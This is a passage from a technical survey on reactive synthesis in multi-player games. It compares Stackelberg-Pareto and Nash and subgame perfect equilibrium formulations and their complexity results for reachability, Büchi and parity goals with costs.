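Bruyère, Fievet and colleagues (2022), in *Stackelberg-Pareto Synthesis (Extended Version)*, show that the win-or-lose version is NEXPTIME-complete for reachability and most other common goals. It is only NP-complete for Büchi goals, and for reachability when the arena is a tree. The problem is also fixed-parameter tractable, for parameters that include the number of environment goals.

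With costs, Brihaye, Bruyère and Reghem prove NEXPTIME-completeness when all targets, including the system's, use the same weight function. The main step is to show that if a solution exists, some solution has Pareto-optimal costs at most exponential in the input size. From this they obtain a solution with at most exponential memory, which an algorithm can guess and check. With a common weight function, cutting a cycle that contains no first visit to a target lowers the cost of every target still ahead by the same amount. These amounts may differ if each target has its own weight function, and the problem is then still NEXPTIME-hard, but nobody has shown that it is in NEXPTIME.

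Joint agreement is the better model when the parts of the environment can settle on trade-offs and keep to them, for instance when one operator runs a whole fleet of robots. It is less convincing for independent owners who merely negotiate. "Take" is Pareto-optimal, but it gives player 1 a cost of 3, and player 1 can secure a cost of 2 by stopping. A single operator might accept the higher cost for one robot to help another, but an independent player 1 would not.

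### The case for Nash equilibrium

Bruyère and colleagues, in their work on reachability costs, concede that subgame perfect equilibrium describes rational behaviour on graphs better. They start with Nash equilibrium because it is easier to handle. The results for reachability with costs show a similar difference between Nash equilibrium and Pareto-optimality:

| Task | Nash equilibrium | Pareto-optimality |
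|---|---|---|
| verifying one given strategy | coNP-complete | Π₂ᴾ-complete |
| verifying all strategies a machine permits | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| cooperative synthesis | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The class Π₂ᴾ contains both NP and coNP and lies within PSPACE. Each of its problems is to decide whether, for every short x, there is a short y that passes a quick test. Here x is a play that costs the system too much, and y is another play that the environment would prefer.

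For subgame perfect responses, Brice and colleagues show that verifying a given strategy is PSPACE-complete when every edge costs 1. The difference disappears with parity aims, for which verification is coNP-complete for both kinds of equilibrium. The 2026 work on subgame perfection covers the problem of deciding, in games with finitely many possible payoffs, whether some equilibrium gives each player at least a given payoff. If the number of payoffs per player is fixed, this problem is PSPACE-complete for Nash equilibria but remains EXPTIME-complete for subgame perfect ones.

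The Nash guarantee is also more cautious than the subgame perfect one, sometimes with good reason. Subgame perfection assumes that only the system can commit to a strategy in advance. If player 2 is also an installed program, it may move to P simply because its code prescribes that move, and player 1 would be right to stop at D. Of the two guarantees, only the one against all Nash equilibria covers this case.

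Because of this caution, some systems have no solution under Nash equilibrium even though they would do well against any environment whose threats are credible. In that case, a designer can still try subgame perfect responses, provided there is reason to believe that no player in the environment is committed to carrying out a threat.
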